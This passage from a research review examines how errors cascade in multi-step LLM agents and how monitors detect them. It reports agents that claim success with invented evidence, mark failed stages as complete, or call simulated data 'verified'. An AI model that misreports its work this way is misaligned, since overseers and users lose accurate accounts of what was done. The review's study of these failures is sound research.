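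The experimenter caused the error, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the overall rise. The larger figure is less reliable because it covers only runs selected by what happened after the change. Gurram's scorer also fails any run that never repeats the altered call correctly, even if the answer is right. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 failed this way. But in 135 of those, the answer also contained values that the correct tool results did not support, so in most of the 286 pairs the error still affected the answer the user received.

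Two models seemed unaffected by the change. Gemini 2.0 Flash had an error rate of about 95% with or without it, because it ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. GPT-4o-mini often sent badly formed calls that never executed. An agent that doesn't use its tools can't pass on their errors, so a small effect in this kind of test doesn't necessarily mean the model is robust.

The result also depends heavily on how the runs are scored. Gurram's program measured a rise of 22.0 percentage points, but a panel of three language models judging the same runs found a rise of only 2.5. The judges saw a description of the task but not the correct tool results, so they could not reliably tell Manchester's temperature from London's. The size of the effect could also differ a good deal in other settings, because Gurram's tools were simulated, the prompt did not show the exact form of the arguments, and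 all seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### When mistakes in the history cause new ones

An early wrong value can make later results wrong even if the model makes no new mistakes. Mistakes in the history also make new ones more likely, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers, and it uses no tools. Each turn names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They kept the history the same length to separate the effect of errors from the effect of length.

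Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger models stayed more accurate over long histories, but they were no better at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect after 100 turns of correct history but less accurate when the history contained mistakes.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the history, and their new reasoning did not refer back to old answers. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Asking them to recheck the total gave mixed results, partly because the checks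 filled up the context and partly because the models made mistakes while checking. Showing only the most recent turns worked well, but this is possible only because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured several kinds of error within the same run. The model, Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record it had to write a running count, copy a code and add two numbers. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the count in the model's latest answer by 10 at around step 100. In all 20 runs the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model kept correctly adding one to a wrong number, so the error cascaded without any new mistakes. When every later message began with the true count, all 20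 runs returned to it within two steps.

Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record caused counting errors in all 20 runs, without any planted error. On one of the two machines that ran the test, 63% of lines then had a wrong count. The model still copied codes and added numbers about as accurately as before, as expected if an error spreads only to steps that depend on it. However, the uncertainty is large enough that copying and addition errors could have risen by 60%, so the result does not contradict self-conditioning.

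Serval also tested ways to correct the count while the irrelevant text continued. Over 200 steps, 15 of 20 runs lost count without help, and none did when the true count preceded every message. Neutral text of the same length did not help. When runs received a single reminder after their first error, only four of 15 then kept the right count to the end. The experimenter supplied the true count, and a working agent would need some other trustworthy source. The evidence also comes from one small model on one artificial task, with reasoning mode turned off. In the work of Sinha and colleagues, turning that mode on removed self-conditioning.

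*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of test to tool calls. The agent calculates MD5, a standard algorithm that turns a message into a short fingerprint through a long series of dependent operations. One part of the system keeps track of the current values and another does the arithmetic. Tests with planted errors confirmed that each failed run had a single original error that corrupted everything after it. Most of these original errors came from putting values in the wrong order or from skipping or repeating a step, and few from arithmetic. Because MD5 scrambles its input so thoroughly that almost any error changes the result, the experiment is better evidence of where errors start than of how readily they spread in ordinary work.

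### Errors inside a single call

A single tool call also has stages that depend on each other: the model chooses a tool, fills in the arguments and interprets the result. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) disturbed these stages separately for seven models. The models succeeded 97.9% of the time without a disturbance. Average success was 91.8% with altered tool names and descriptions, 77.3% with unclear or misleading requests, 68.8% with execution faults such as timeouts, and 45.5% with damaged tool results. Some of the damaged results could not support a correct answer. In the version that removed the most evidence, a human reviewer could recover at least part of the answer in only 7 of 20 cases.

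The benchmark also reports a *cascade rate*, the share of failures whose visible symptom differs from the source that the scoring program assigns. For example, a wrong argument may follow from choosing the wrong tool. The rate was 35.2% for altered tool descriptions, 63.8% for execution faults and 0.3% for damaged results. These cascades occur within a single call, so the rate does not measure how often an error in one call causes an error in the next.

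The figure for execution faults is also hard to interpret. Zheng and colleagues suggest that execution can expose earlier errors in choosing a tool or filling in its arguments, but their breakdown traces 97.6% of failures in that group to the execution stage itself. They also checked whether correcting the assigned source of each of 98 failures would rescue the task. It did in 71 cases, but in none of those with execution faults. The 71 include all 48 failures with a single fault, which is close to true by definition because correcting that fault leaves no others. The 28 failures classed as cascades are more informative, and 23 of them recovered.

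A small follow-up with GPT-5.4-mini tested the diagnosis. When altered tool names caused the model to choose the wrong tool, adding familiar names beside them raised its success from 21 of 30 tasks to all 30. When requests were unclear, many apparent argument errors also began with the wrong tool. Instructions to reason carefully about arguments did not correct that earlier error, and the score stayed at 21 of 30.

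### Repairing the early error

Planted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own. *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead repaired natural errors in MetaGPT, a programming system in which some agents write the requirements and design before others write the code. The researchers traced 100 random failures by hand. In 83, an agent had passed on a flawed intermediate output. When the researchers corrected that output and ran the system again, it produced correct code in 78 of the 83 cases. The other 17 failed runs had either exceeded their limit on attempts or stopped too soon, and repeating the problematic phase fixed six of them.

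This is strong evidence that flawed plans and designs caused many of the failures, but probably not all 78. Some runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction, and the experiment did not include plain reruns for comparison. A person who corrects a design after seeing the program fail may also add part of the solution to it. The 83 cases can't be used to estimate how often a flawed output leads to failure, because the sample contained no successful runs.

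In the main experiment in CAM, Lyu and colleagues started from tasks that MetaGPT had solved and used a language model to plant plausible errors in 12 kinds of intermediate output. Later agents sometimes corrected these errors, and errors in some kinds of output rarely affected the result on their own. In 78.8% of cases, for example, a wrong entry for the programming language affected the result only in combination with other errors. Upstream errors are therefore less damaging when the same information appears in more than one place. The system used GPT-4o-mini and two open coding models of similar age, and newer models may correct more errors.

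GPT-4o had much more difficulty than the researchers in finding the output to repair. Given all the intermediate outputs from 100 failed runs, it identified the output responsible for the failure in 41% of the runs. A training method that relies on such a model to locate errors would often penalise the wrong step.

### Interventions on realistic tasks

Planting an error measures its effect, but not how often agents make it. In the number chain and the MD5 calculation, nearly every step depends on the one before, whereas in a real task an agent may be able to look something up again or reach the answer another way. Interventions on more realistic tasks can test whether the same effects appear there, though with less control.

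In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on long data-analysis sessions built from public notebooks. Sessions average about 33 requests, and later requests often reuse earlier results. Once during each session, the researchers cleared the variables and results stored in the agent's code environment but kept the conversation. They compared accuracy on the remaining requests with accuracy in a run that had kept everything. Clearing the environment slightly improved accuracy in sessions that had been going badly and substantially reduced it in sessions that had been going well.

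Xu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between removing corrupted values and losing useful ones. That is plausible, but chance would produce a similar pattern. They grouped sessions by their accuracy without the reset, and sessions that did unusually badly in one run tend to do better in the next, and unusually good ones worse, whether or not anyone clears their variables. A second run without a reset would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

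*Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports a more targeted intervention on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks for agents. A language model marked the step where each failed run first went wrong. The experimenters then restored the computer to an earlier state, such as the one just before the error, and let the agent try again. The agent solved significantly more tasks this way than by starting over with the same number of retries.

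The result suggests that the work before the error was worth keeping and that the agent could often finish the task from there. Measuring the effect of the error itself would require comparing these runs with runs resumed just after it. The experiment also depends on restoring the computer to its exact earlier state, which is impossible after an irreversible action.

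## What records of failed runs show

Researchers read the records of ordinary runs and mark where each one went wrong to learn how often agents make early mistakes on their own, when they make them, and how often they repair them. The tasks are more realistic than number chains, but the marking depends on judgement, because a reader who already knows that a run failed has to decide which step caused the failure, usually without testing whether a better step would have prevented it.

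### Early errors and late signs

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Tests check the machine's final state, and 1,184 of the runs failed them. Seven models, all released in 2025, each worked inside three scaffolds (software that passes commands and results between a model and the machine). The 21 combinations passed between 19% and 45% of their tasks.

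The researchers marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, the *lock-in* (the point after which the agent never recovered), and the first visible sign of trouble.

| Event in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign, in runs that had one | about 16 |
| End of the run | 27 |

The median window between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, even though the two medians in the table are five steps apart. Both can be right because some runs had very long windows. The window was zero steps in 39% of failed runs, one or two in 17%, and three or more in 44%, including 239 runs where it was more than ten. The median therefore describes few of the runs.

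Early steps seem somewhat riskier than later ones, but less so than the figure of step 7 of 27 suggests. A run has at most one decisive error, so a later step can contain it only if no earlier step did. If every step had the same chance of an unrepaired error, a chance of about 4% would make 66% of 27-step runs fail, matching the failure rate of these runs. The median decisive error would then come at about step 10.

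*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. The error that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. The failed answer, or the end of the run if there was no answer, came later by a median of 67% of the run's length.

### A website in the wrong folder

In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to search for the repository and move into it with `cd`. The command printed nothing. GPT-5 took this as success, but it was still in the starting folder. The search had probably found no repository, in which case this command stays in the current folder and reports no error.

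Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6, when GPT-5 settled on the wrong folder. From step 7 to step 22, it wrote every page of the site and received no error message. At step 23, it tried to record the pages in Git, which returned the error "not a git repository".

This cascade began with a silent error. The pages may have been good, but they were all in the wrong place. A program that checks only whether commands run would also have given the `cd` command full marks.

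In this example, "lock-in" at step 6 means that the agent never corrected its course after that step. It could still have done so, since the pages still existed at step 23 and an agent that understood the message could probably have moved them to the right folder. Zhao and colleagues make the same point by calling these errors only "empirically unrecoverable". The median window of one step therefore measures how soon agents stopped correcting their course, and a correction might still have worked after that.

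In another run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder with special access rules. It used `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and received a message that `sudo` was not installed. It then joined two commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. The first created the folder without `sudo`, and the second used `sudo` to create a user group. The same message came back, which meant that the first command had succeeded and the folder now existed. Gemini evidently had the rights it needed, but it concluded that it lacked permission and built everything somewhere else.

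Zhao and colleagues use the term *false premise* for an assumption that the agent acts on without checking. False premises caused 30.7% of decisive errors, more than any other category. In another 27%, the agent neglected a stated requirement, misread an output, ignored contrary evidence or skipped a basic check. Lack of knowledge or skill accounted for 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment for 9.4%. So in more than half of the failures, the agent already had the information it needed to avoid the decisive error, or could easily have obtained it.

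### Disagreement over the decisive step

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for Zhao and colleagues. Two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. They agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for the three marked steps (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But both worked from the same draft, and they might have agreed less without it.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a separate instance of Claude annotated each run. The study includes no human check of these labels, but it compares 88 of them with earlier human labels from Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs. Claude and the human labellers chose the same step in 40 runs (45%) and were within one step of each other in 52 (59%). Claude chose an earlier step in 37 runs, by a median of three steps, and a later one in 11.

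The labels agreed to within one step 66% of the time in the shorter runs, which typically have nine or ten steps, and 45% of the time in the longer ones. Two labels placed at random in a ten-step run would be that close 28% of the time, so chance could explain part of the agreement in the shorter runs.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Human labellers marked the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude looked for the earliest error that led to it. In the flight example, an agent might write in its plan that the next flight is next month, and later send that month to the booking tool. One labeller could reasonably choose the plan and another the tool call. Designers of step-level rewards face the same choice, which determines whether training discourages the false belief or the call that acted on it.

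Other disagreements point to problems with the human labels. In 26 of the 58 longer Who&When runs, a content filter at the model's provider crashed the agent in charge. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed a different agent for 21 of these 25 failures, usually the one that browsed the web. The blamed agent may have made a mistake, but it did not write the answer that graders marked wrong.

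Some runs may not have a single decisive step. In 34 of the 95 runs, Claude recorded a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure, so correcting the first might not have prevented it.

A researcher can test a label by correcting the suspected step and running the agent again, as Lyu and colleagues did with flawed designs in MetaGPT. Neither of these two studies did this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in something like the plan or the task description, which a restored agent would follow again. Both numbers are Claude's judgements from reading the records, and actual reruns might give different ones.

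### Contrary evidence and failed repairs

Agents often had a chance to notice their mistake. In 68 of the 95 multi-agent runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 runs (88%), the evidence was visible to an agent that did not act on it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these 60 runs, and acknowledged it but carried on in the other 19. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

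The same study describes a run from a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Two of the screens it saw contained evidence of the mistake.

In 34 of the 95 runs, an agent responded to a problem, usually by retrying or changing its plan, but no response fully removed the error. This result is almost guaranteed because the sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which an agent removed the error would probably have succeeded. The 72% figure is similarly limited because it does not measure how often agents use contrary evidence when it appears.

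Zhao and colleagues also examined successful runs and found that in 71% of them the agent had recovered from at least one error. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, while failed attempts lasted 12. These figures do not give a recovery rate for all errors, because the errors in successful runs may have been easier to repair, and failed runs may also contain earlier errors that the agent repaired.

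Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). Agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, but in only 37% of the failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends more on acting on a signal than on seeing one. The comparison exaggerates the difference, though, because it counts responses in failed runs only before lock-in. Half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12, often before any visible sign, while agents in successful runs had until the end to respond. Successful runs would therefore show a higher percentage even if agents were equally likely to respond to any given signal in both groups.

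Most agents kept working after lock-in. The table shows the main activity in the rest of each failed run and each activity's share of all steps after lock-in.

| Main activity after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops almost at once | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
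| Runs checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Agents that repaired the wrong problem had detected an error but misdiagnosed it, so a warning alone would not have helped them. Invented evidence appeared in 26% of failed runs, including runs where it occurred alongside other activities. In 84% of cases it began at or after lock-in, which suggests that it usually resulted from the failure rather than causing it.

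### Recovery from one step to the next

*SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured recovery more directly, on 259 science tasks with a library of 1,780 specialised tools. Its recovery rate is the chance that an agent's next action is correct after a mistake. For Claude Sonnet 4, this rate was 40% at steps 2 and 3, 57% at steps 6 and 7, 9% at steps 8 and 9, and 63% at steps 10 to 12. For the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell from 29% to 10% and stayed low.

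Shen and colleagues interpret Claude's pattern as a difficult middle phase that strong models can escape. But with only 259 tasks, each range of steps probably contains few mistakes, so a swing from 9% to 63% could be largely chance. The runs that reach step 10 are also a selected group. The weaker model's decline is easier to believe, but it may occur because errors later in a run are harder.

The researchers also analysed 6,617 failed tool calls across all the models. The median model changed its action after only 32.9% of them and usually sent exactly the same call again. Retrying the same tool with different arguments succeeded 6.6% of the time, and switching to another tool or approach succeeded 15.3% of the time. These errors were visible to the models, so an error message does not ensure a repair. The most successful model in the study was GPT-5, so current models may respond better.

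All these measures cover only the next action. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, successful recoveries took a median of five steps, so a one-step measure would miss many of them. It could also count a correct but irrelevant action as a recovery.

Shen and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on worked examples, some of which contained a failed call followed by a corrected one. Its success rate rose from 23.4% to 30.1%. A version trained on examples without the failed calls reached 26.6%. Practice at recovery could plausibly explain the difference, but they compared final success rates, not how often each version repaired its errors. In one of the four subjects, materials science, the version trained without failed calls did better, at 14.7% against 9.1%.

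### Catching a failure while it happens

Most of these labels come from people or models that knew how the run ended. Zhao and colleagues tested how much a monitor could detect without that knowledge by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and judge whether the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 such excerpts from 600 runs, half of which failed.

The monitor flagged 28.8% of the excerpts that had passed lock-in when it had the task's name and main requirements, and 18.2% when it had only the name. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, and it raised false alarms on only 2% to 3% of early excerpts from successful runs. But it rarely gave advance warning, flagging between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in, with a median lead time of zero.

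The requirements helped most with errors that look reasonable out of context. They raised detection of neglected requirements from 3% to 22% and of false premises from 15% to 32%. Detection of obstacles in the environment, which usually cause obvious trouble, rose only from 38% to 42%.

The detection rate is low partly because whether a run has locked in depends on what the agent does afterwards. At step 6 of the website task, a monitor could in principle detect that the agent was in the wrong folder, but it could not predict that the agent would never check. A monitor might do better if it looked for errors whether or not the agent would later repair them, or if it could run its own commands, since a single command prints the current folder. Still, the result is a reason for caution about learned judges that score each step as it happens, because they often work from much the same information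 as this monitor.

### How many wrong answers are cascades

To count cascades, researchers have to decide whether each wrong answer came from a new mistake or an earlier one. Xu and colleagues made this distinction in LongDS-Bench, their set of long data-analysis sessions. They define a cascade error as an answer that is "locally correct but fails" because it uses wrong intermediate results from earlier requests.

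Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assigned a main cause to each of 3,207 wrong answers from five models, using the reference code and the tested model's code for every request. Three causes were specific to long sessions: cascades, choosing or restoring the wrong version of an earlier result, and forgetting an earlier rule. Together they accounted for between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi-K2.6) of wrong answers. Cascades were the largest of the three. If that holds for each model, cascades caused at least 17% of GPT-5.4's wrong answers and at least 23% of Kimi-K2.6's, and the true shares could be much higher. The 52% and 69% totals also include new mistakes in handling earlier results, so they are not rates of cascading.

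Three people relabelled 200 of the answers without seeing Codex's labels. Their labels matched Codex's 81.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. That is good agreement for this kind of judgement, although it was weaker in some of the less common categories.

A share of wrong answers differs from a share of mistakes because one mistake can make several answers wrong. If an agent builds a faulty table at the fifth request and reuses it correctly in ten later ones, it gives eleven wrong answers, of which one is an original mistake and ten are cascade errors. Preventing the original mistake could correct all eleven, unless the agent would have made new mistakes in some of them.

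Accuracy on LongDS-Bench fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a session, but cascades were not the only reason. Accuracy averaged 44.4% on requests that set up a new analysis and 22.2% on requests to return to an earlier version of the analysis. Requests to return can only come later in a session, so some later requests are harder regardless of any earlier mistakes. Earlier mistakes may also make new ones more likely, as in the self-conditioning experiments, but the labels don't measure that effect.

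### Inherited and fresh failures in current models

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 69 long programming tasks. Each task is a series of 5 to 15 requests, such as building an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updating it for each later version. The paper calls each request a step, but "stage" is clearer because an agent may spend hours and many tool calls on one. Each stage starts from the code the agent left at the end of the previous one. Each stage also has its own tests, mostly hidden from the agent, and a run solves its task only if it passes all the tests for every stage.

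Claude Opus 5.5 did best, solving the task in 18.5% of its runs. It passed 56.8% of individual stages. On 38 of the 69 tasks, every model failed all four attempts.

Agents often went on to the next stage without noticing a failure. In a sample of final reports, they described 52% of failed stages as complete, with no mention of a problem. In another 26%, they named a specific problem but stopped anyway. Time was rarely the reason, since only 12% of failed stages came within five minutes of the limit. Agents' reports of success were also weak evidence that a stage had succeeded, because 57% of the stages they reported as complete had failed, compared with 65% of all stages. Claude Opus 5.5's reports were more reliable, since only 26% of the stages it reported as complete had failed.

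Many agents had tested their work only against their own understanding of the task. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 built a program for laying out web pages that passed every public test but gave some elements the wrong size. The public tests included two cases of the kind of layout where this error occurred, and the hidden tests included 22. In another run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw "not a number" where the documentation required zero, but accepted it because the previous release's code returned the same value.

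Agents passed 70.2% of the stages that came after a pass but only 14.1% of those that came after a failure. Cascading errors could explain this gap, but so could differences between models and tasks. Suppose that three-eighths of runs pass each stage with a probability of 77%, the rest pass each stage with a probability of 5%, and an earlier failure has no effect on later stages. Agents would then still pass 70% of stages after a pass and 14% after a failure.

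The published totals give a rough upper limit on how many failures were inherited from earlier failed stages. The 2,484 runs averaged 8.3 stages each. About 91% of the runs failed at least one stage, and 65% of all stages failed. About one failed stage in six was therefore the first failure in its run, so it cannot have been inherited from an earlier failed stage, although a hidden flaw in code that passed could still have caused it. The other five-sixths followed an earlier failure, and each could be inherited, new or both.

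Most runs also first failed very early, when they had little or no earlier work of their own to build on. Only 34.9% of runs had passed every stage so far in the first fifth of the stages, and 9.0% had in the last fifth. The pass rate for individual stages fell more slowly, from 40.7% to 27.8%, and that drop includes the effect of any increase in difficulty as well as inherited errors.

The kind of task also matters. In the 18 tasks about speeding up existing software, 94.3% of stages produced correct output. Of the stages that failed, 88.2% were correct but not fast enough. Each stage deals with a different group of functions, so slow code in one usually does little harm to the next, and most of these failures probably didn't carry over from earlier stages. Tasks that move a program through successive versions give errors more opportunity to carry over, because later versions keep most of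 the earlier behaviour. Models solved only 2.9% of the runs on those tasks, compared with 15.0% on the speed tasks.

Zeng and colleagues give stage-by-stage results for one of the version tasks. In this task, agents write software that processes Ethereum transactions, then update it for 14 successive versions of the Ethereum rules. The nine models made 36 attempts in total.

| Stages | Examples of what was new | Attempts that passed each stage, out of 36 |
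|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | The basic system, then early rule changes | 15, 16, 15, 13, 14, 14, 15 |
| 8 to 11 | New transaction types, new fees, proof of stake | 12, 10, 10, 11 |
| 12 to 14 | "Blob" transactions, new cryptographic operations | 6, 3, 6 |

In 21 of the 36 attempts, the agent failed the first stage, where there were no earlier errors to inherit. The number of passes then hardly changed for six stages. This could be because unrepaired errors kept the same attempts failing, or because the same models were weaker throughout. The sharp fall at stage 12 coincides with difficult new features, which suggests that those features caused it rather than earlier errors.

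A failure at one stage does not always cause a failure at the next. Only three attempts passed stage 13, so they must be the same three that passed all 14 stages. Six attempts passed stage 14, so three of them had failed stage 13. Either those agents repaired the problem or the final tests did not depend on it.

To properly distinguish inherited failures from new ones, researchers would have to rerun each stage starting from a correct reference solution, much as Noorain and colleagues did for simple tool calls. Zeng and colleagues already have a reference solution for every stage and list this experiment as future work.

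## When generated code is too complex and fails to run

An agent that runs code can put a whole task into a single tool call, so the model makes every decision in the program before it gets any results. If one decision is wrong, the program may stop with an error and lose the work it already did. If the program runs to the end, errors can cascade within that single step, where the model has no chance to detect them.

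### One long script or four short calls

In an invented example, a user asks for a shop's March revenue in euros, and the agent writes an 80-line script that fetches 1,200 orders, parses their dates, merges the orders with a table of exchange rates and adds them up. One order has an unusual date format, so the script stops at the parsing stage. The error message includes the date, but the fetched orders are lost when the program ends, and the merge hasn't been tested. The agent corrects the date handling and runs everything again. This time the script prints a total, but it is too low because the exchange-rate table has no entry for Swiss francs, so the merge dropped 150 orders without raising an error.

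Now suppose the agent makes four calls, saves each result to a file and prints the number of rows each time. The bad date makes only the second call fail. After the third call, the row count falls from 1,200 to 1,050, and the agent can investigate the drop before it calculates a total.

Longer scripts also take more work to repair. If each stage has a 10% chance of crashing and the agent rewrites the whole script after every crash, a four-stage script takes about 1.5 attempts on average, or 6.1 stages of writing. Using a separate call for each stage takes 4.4. With 20 stages, the averages are about 165 for a single script and 22 for separate calls. In practice, an agent that keeps its script in a file can correct one line, which removes most of the difference.

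Much of the benefit in the example comes from the row counts, and a long script could also print those, or stop if the count fell. Short calls also have a drawback, since each adds a step and more text to the history. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) compared robot agents that write code with agents that call one tool at a time, both built on GPT-6 Astra. The code-writing agents had a 14% higher success rate and used 65% fewer tokens. Their programs were small, averaging 2.1 physical actions, and in 19% of them one action depended on the result of an earlier one. The tool-calling agents also received three camera images after every move, whether or not they needed them, so bundling was not the only difference. Still, given this result, it is hard to argue that putting several actions into one call is harmful in itself.

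### Scripts that break because of their size

Some developers train their agents to avoid oversized calls. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the KwaiKAT Team at the Chinese company Kuaishou read runs of coding agents by hand and turned recurring faults into criteria for a judge model. One criterion, "Complex python -c Execution", covers long or multi-step programs that an agent types directly into the command line instead of saving to a file. The command line can change this text before Python receives it. Inside double quotation marks, for example, "$500" normally becomes "00" because the command line treats "$5" as an empty variable. The model also has no file to edit, so it has to rewrite the whole program to change one line.

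The judge's findings affect the reward during reinforcement learning, so an agent that does this loses reward. But the KwaiKAT Team does not report the size of the penalty, how often the fault occurs, or any separate test of the criterion. The criterion's inclusion shows that experienced developers consider the habit harmful, but it does not show that penalising the habit reduces failures.

In *ClimateAgent*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared their system for analysing climate data with a simpler baseline, in which GPT-5 wrote up to four candidate programs for each task and the software kept the first that ran. The researchers classified 35 tasks that the baseline failed. Four programs timed out, four had syntax or indentation errors, and 19 failed because of wrongly shaped data, invalid data requests or wrong data types. The other eight failures had miscellaneous causes. Any of these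 errors can occur in a short script, although a long one has more room for them, so the counts do not show that length caused the failures.

Li and colleagues also describe a problem more specific to long scripts. In some tasks, the baseline systems fixed a crash by changing code late in the script, but the change introduced a silent error by overwriting earlier logic that other parts still depended on. In the tropical cyclone tasks, scripts ran an external storm-tracking program, did not check whether it had succeeded, and then tried to read files it had never produced.

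ClimateAgent divides each task into smaller steps with checks between them. It completed all 85 tasks and scored 8.32 out of 10 for report quality, compared with 3.26 for the baseline. But it also had specialist knowledge of climate data, up to eight versions of each download script, and repeated attempts at debugging, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smaller steps. GitHub Copilot, which could revise its code after running it but had no specialist design, scored 6.27.

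In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, a study of financial models by Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), many tool calls failed only because they were too long. The study gave 24 agents 48 tasks each, and every task required a complete spreadsheet workbook that valued a company. An agent could write at most 16,384 tokens per turn, and a call with a longer script could be cut off, leaving an empty command. This happened in 131 of the 1,152 runs. The software then returned a message with the probable cause and advice to work in smaller pieces.

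Most agents recovered, delivering a workbook in 109 of the 131 runs (83%), compared with 88% of the other runs. DeepSeek v4-pro had a command cut off in 44 of its 48 runs and still delivered every workbook. Agents that kept repeating a failing call did worse. Lu and colleagues found 31 runs with at least three identical failing calls in a row, and 15 of those runs delivered nothing. In one, Doubao 2.1-pro sent the same oversized call six times, using 89% of its output, and produced no files. In another, GLM 5.2 failed five times before its sixth attempt happened to fit under the limit, then ran out of time before building the valuation.

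### Whether longer code fails more often

*MLE-Dojo* (2025), a set of machine learning tasks for agents, reports that stronger models write longer, more complex code and are more prone to execution failures. This directly links complexity to execution failure, but the models compared also differ in how they work. For example, o3-mini usually ran its code without validating it first, while GPT-4o validated more often and its errors appeared mainly during validation.

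Coca, Gaynor and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in *ASPERA*. They gave models 250 requests for a digital assistant, such as reorganising a calendar, and each model had one attempt to write a program for each request. They measured *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a program, which rises with each branch or loop.

| Model | Average lines of code, compared with a correct reference program | Average cyclomatic complexity | Tasks solved |
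|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −12.15 | 2.92 | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | −7.3 | 3.82 | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | −5.48 | 4.44 | 45.3% |
| o1-mini | +3.22 | 5.95 | 51.4% |
| o1 | +8.72 | 6.80 | 80.1% |

The most successful models wrote the longest and most complex programs. Crashes made up a larger share of weaker models' errors, and these models often wrote programs that were too short for the task. These results rule out a simple claim that shorter programs work better, but they don't show that longer code is safer, because the models differ in ability.

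Task difficulty skews the comparison in the other direction, since hard tasks tend to need complex code. In the same study, o1 solved all ten simple requests, whose reference programs had an average complexity of 1.9, but only 57% of ten advanced ones, where the average was 9.2. *OmniCode* (2026), a collection of software engineering tasks, similarly finds that agents' unsuccessful code changes are more complex than their successful ones, and treats complexity as a sign of difficulty. *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025) reports that the original change that broke the build had a median of 714.5 changed lines when its agent failed to repair the build, against 75 when it succeeded. These counts also measure the difficulty of the task, not the size of the agent's repair.

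The choice of comparison can reverse a result. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026), a study of 19 coding agents, found that the relation between the length of a run and its success changed direction when it compared different agents on the same task. A study of script length could easily have the same problem.

Lu and colleagues' data come closer to a fair test because all 24 agents attempted the same tasks. GPT-5.6-sol typically wrote one giant script and checked it once, using 2.9 calls per completed task, while Claude Sonnet 5 used 49.6. At least 12.1% of GPT-5.6-sol's calls returned an error, compared with 3.1% of Claude's. But because it made so few calls, GPT-5.6-sol had only about 0.35 errors per task, against about 1.5 for Claude. It also scored higher overall (46.5 against 39.7). The other agents show no clearer pattern. Error rates ranged from 4.5% to 20.2% among the nine agents that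 used fewer than ten calls per task, and from 3.1% to 15.0% among the eight that used more than 30.

The most common Python error in these runs was using a name the program had not defined. Lu and colleagues see it as a sign of large scripts written in pieces, where one piece relies on something an earlier piece should have set up. That probably explains some cases, but in one of their examples the agent had forgotten to import a font style. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied 86,726 programs for contest problems that had failed to compile or had crashed. They also found many undeclared variables and missing imports, so models evidently make these mistakes in self-contained programs too.

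Only an experiment that deliberately changes complexity can separate its effect from those of ability and difficulty. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) did this in *Metrics-in-the-Loop* with four recent models on long programming tasks. After each turn that changed the code, their software gave the agent a list of functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 6, with instructions to simplify them. In some runs it also listed lines that the agent's tests had missed. A control group received the same instructions without the measurements.

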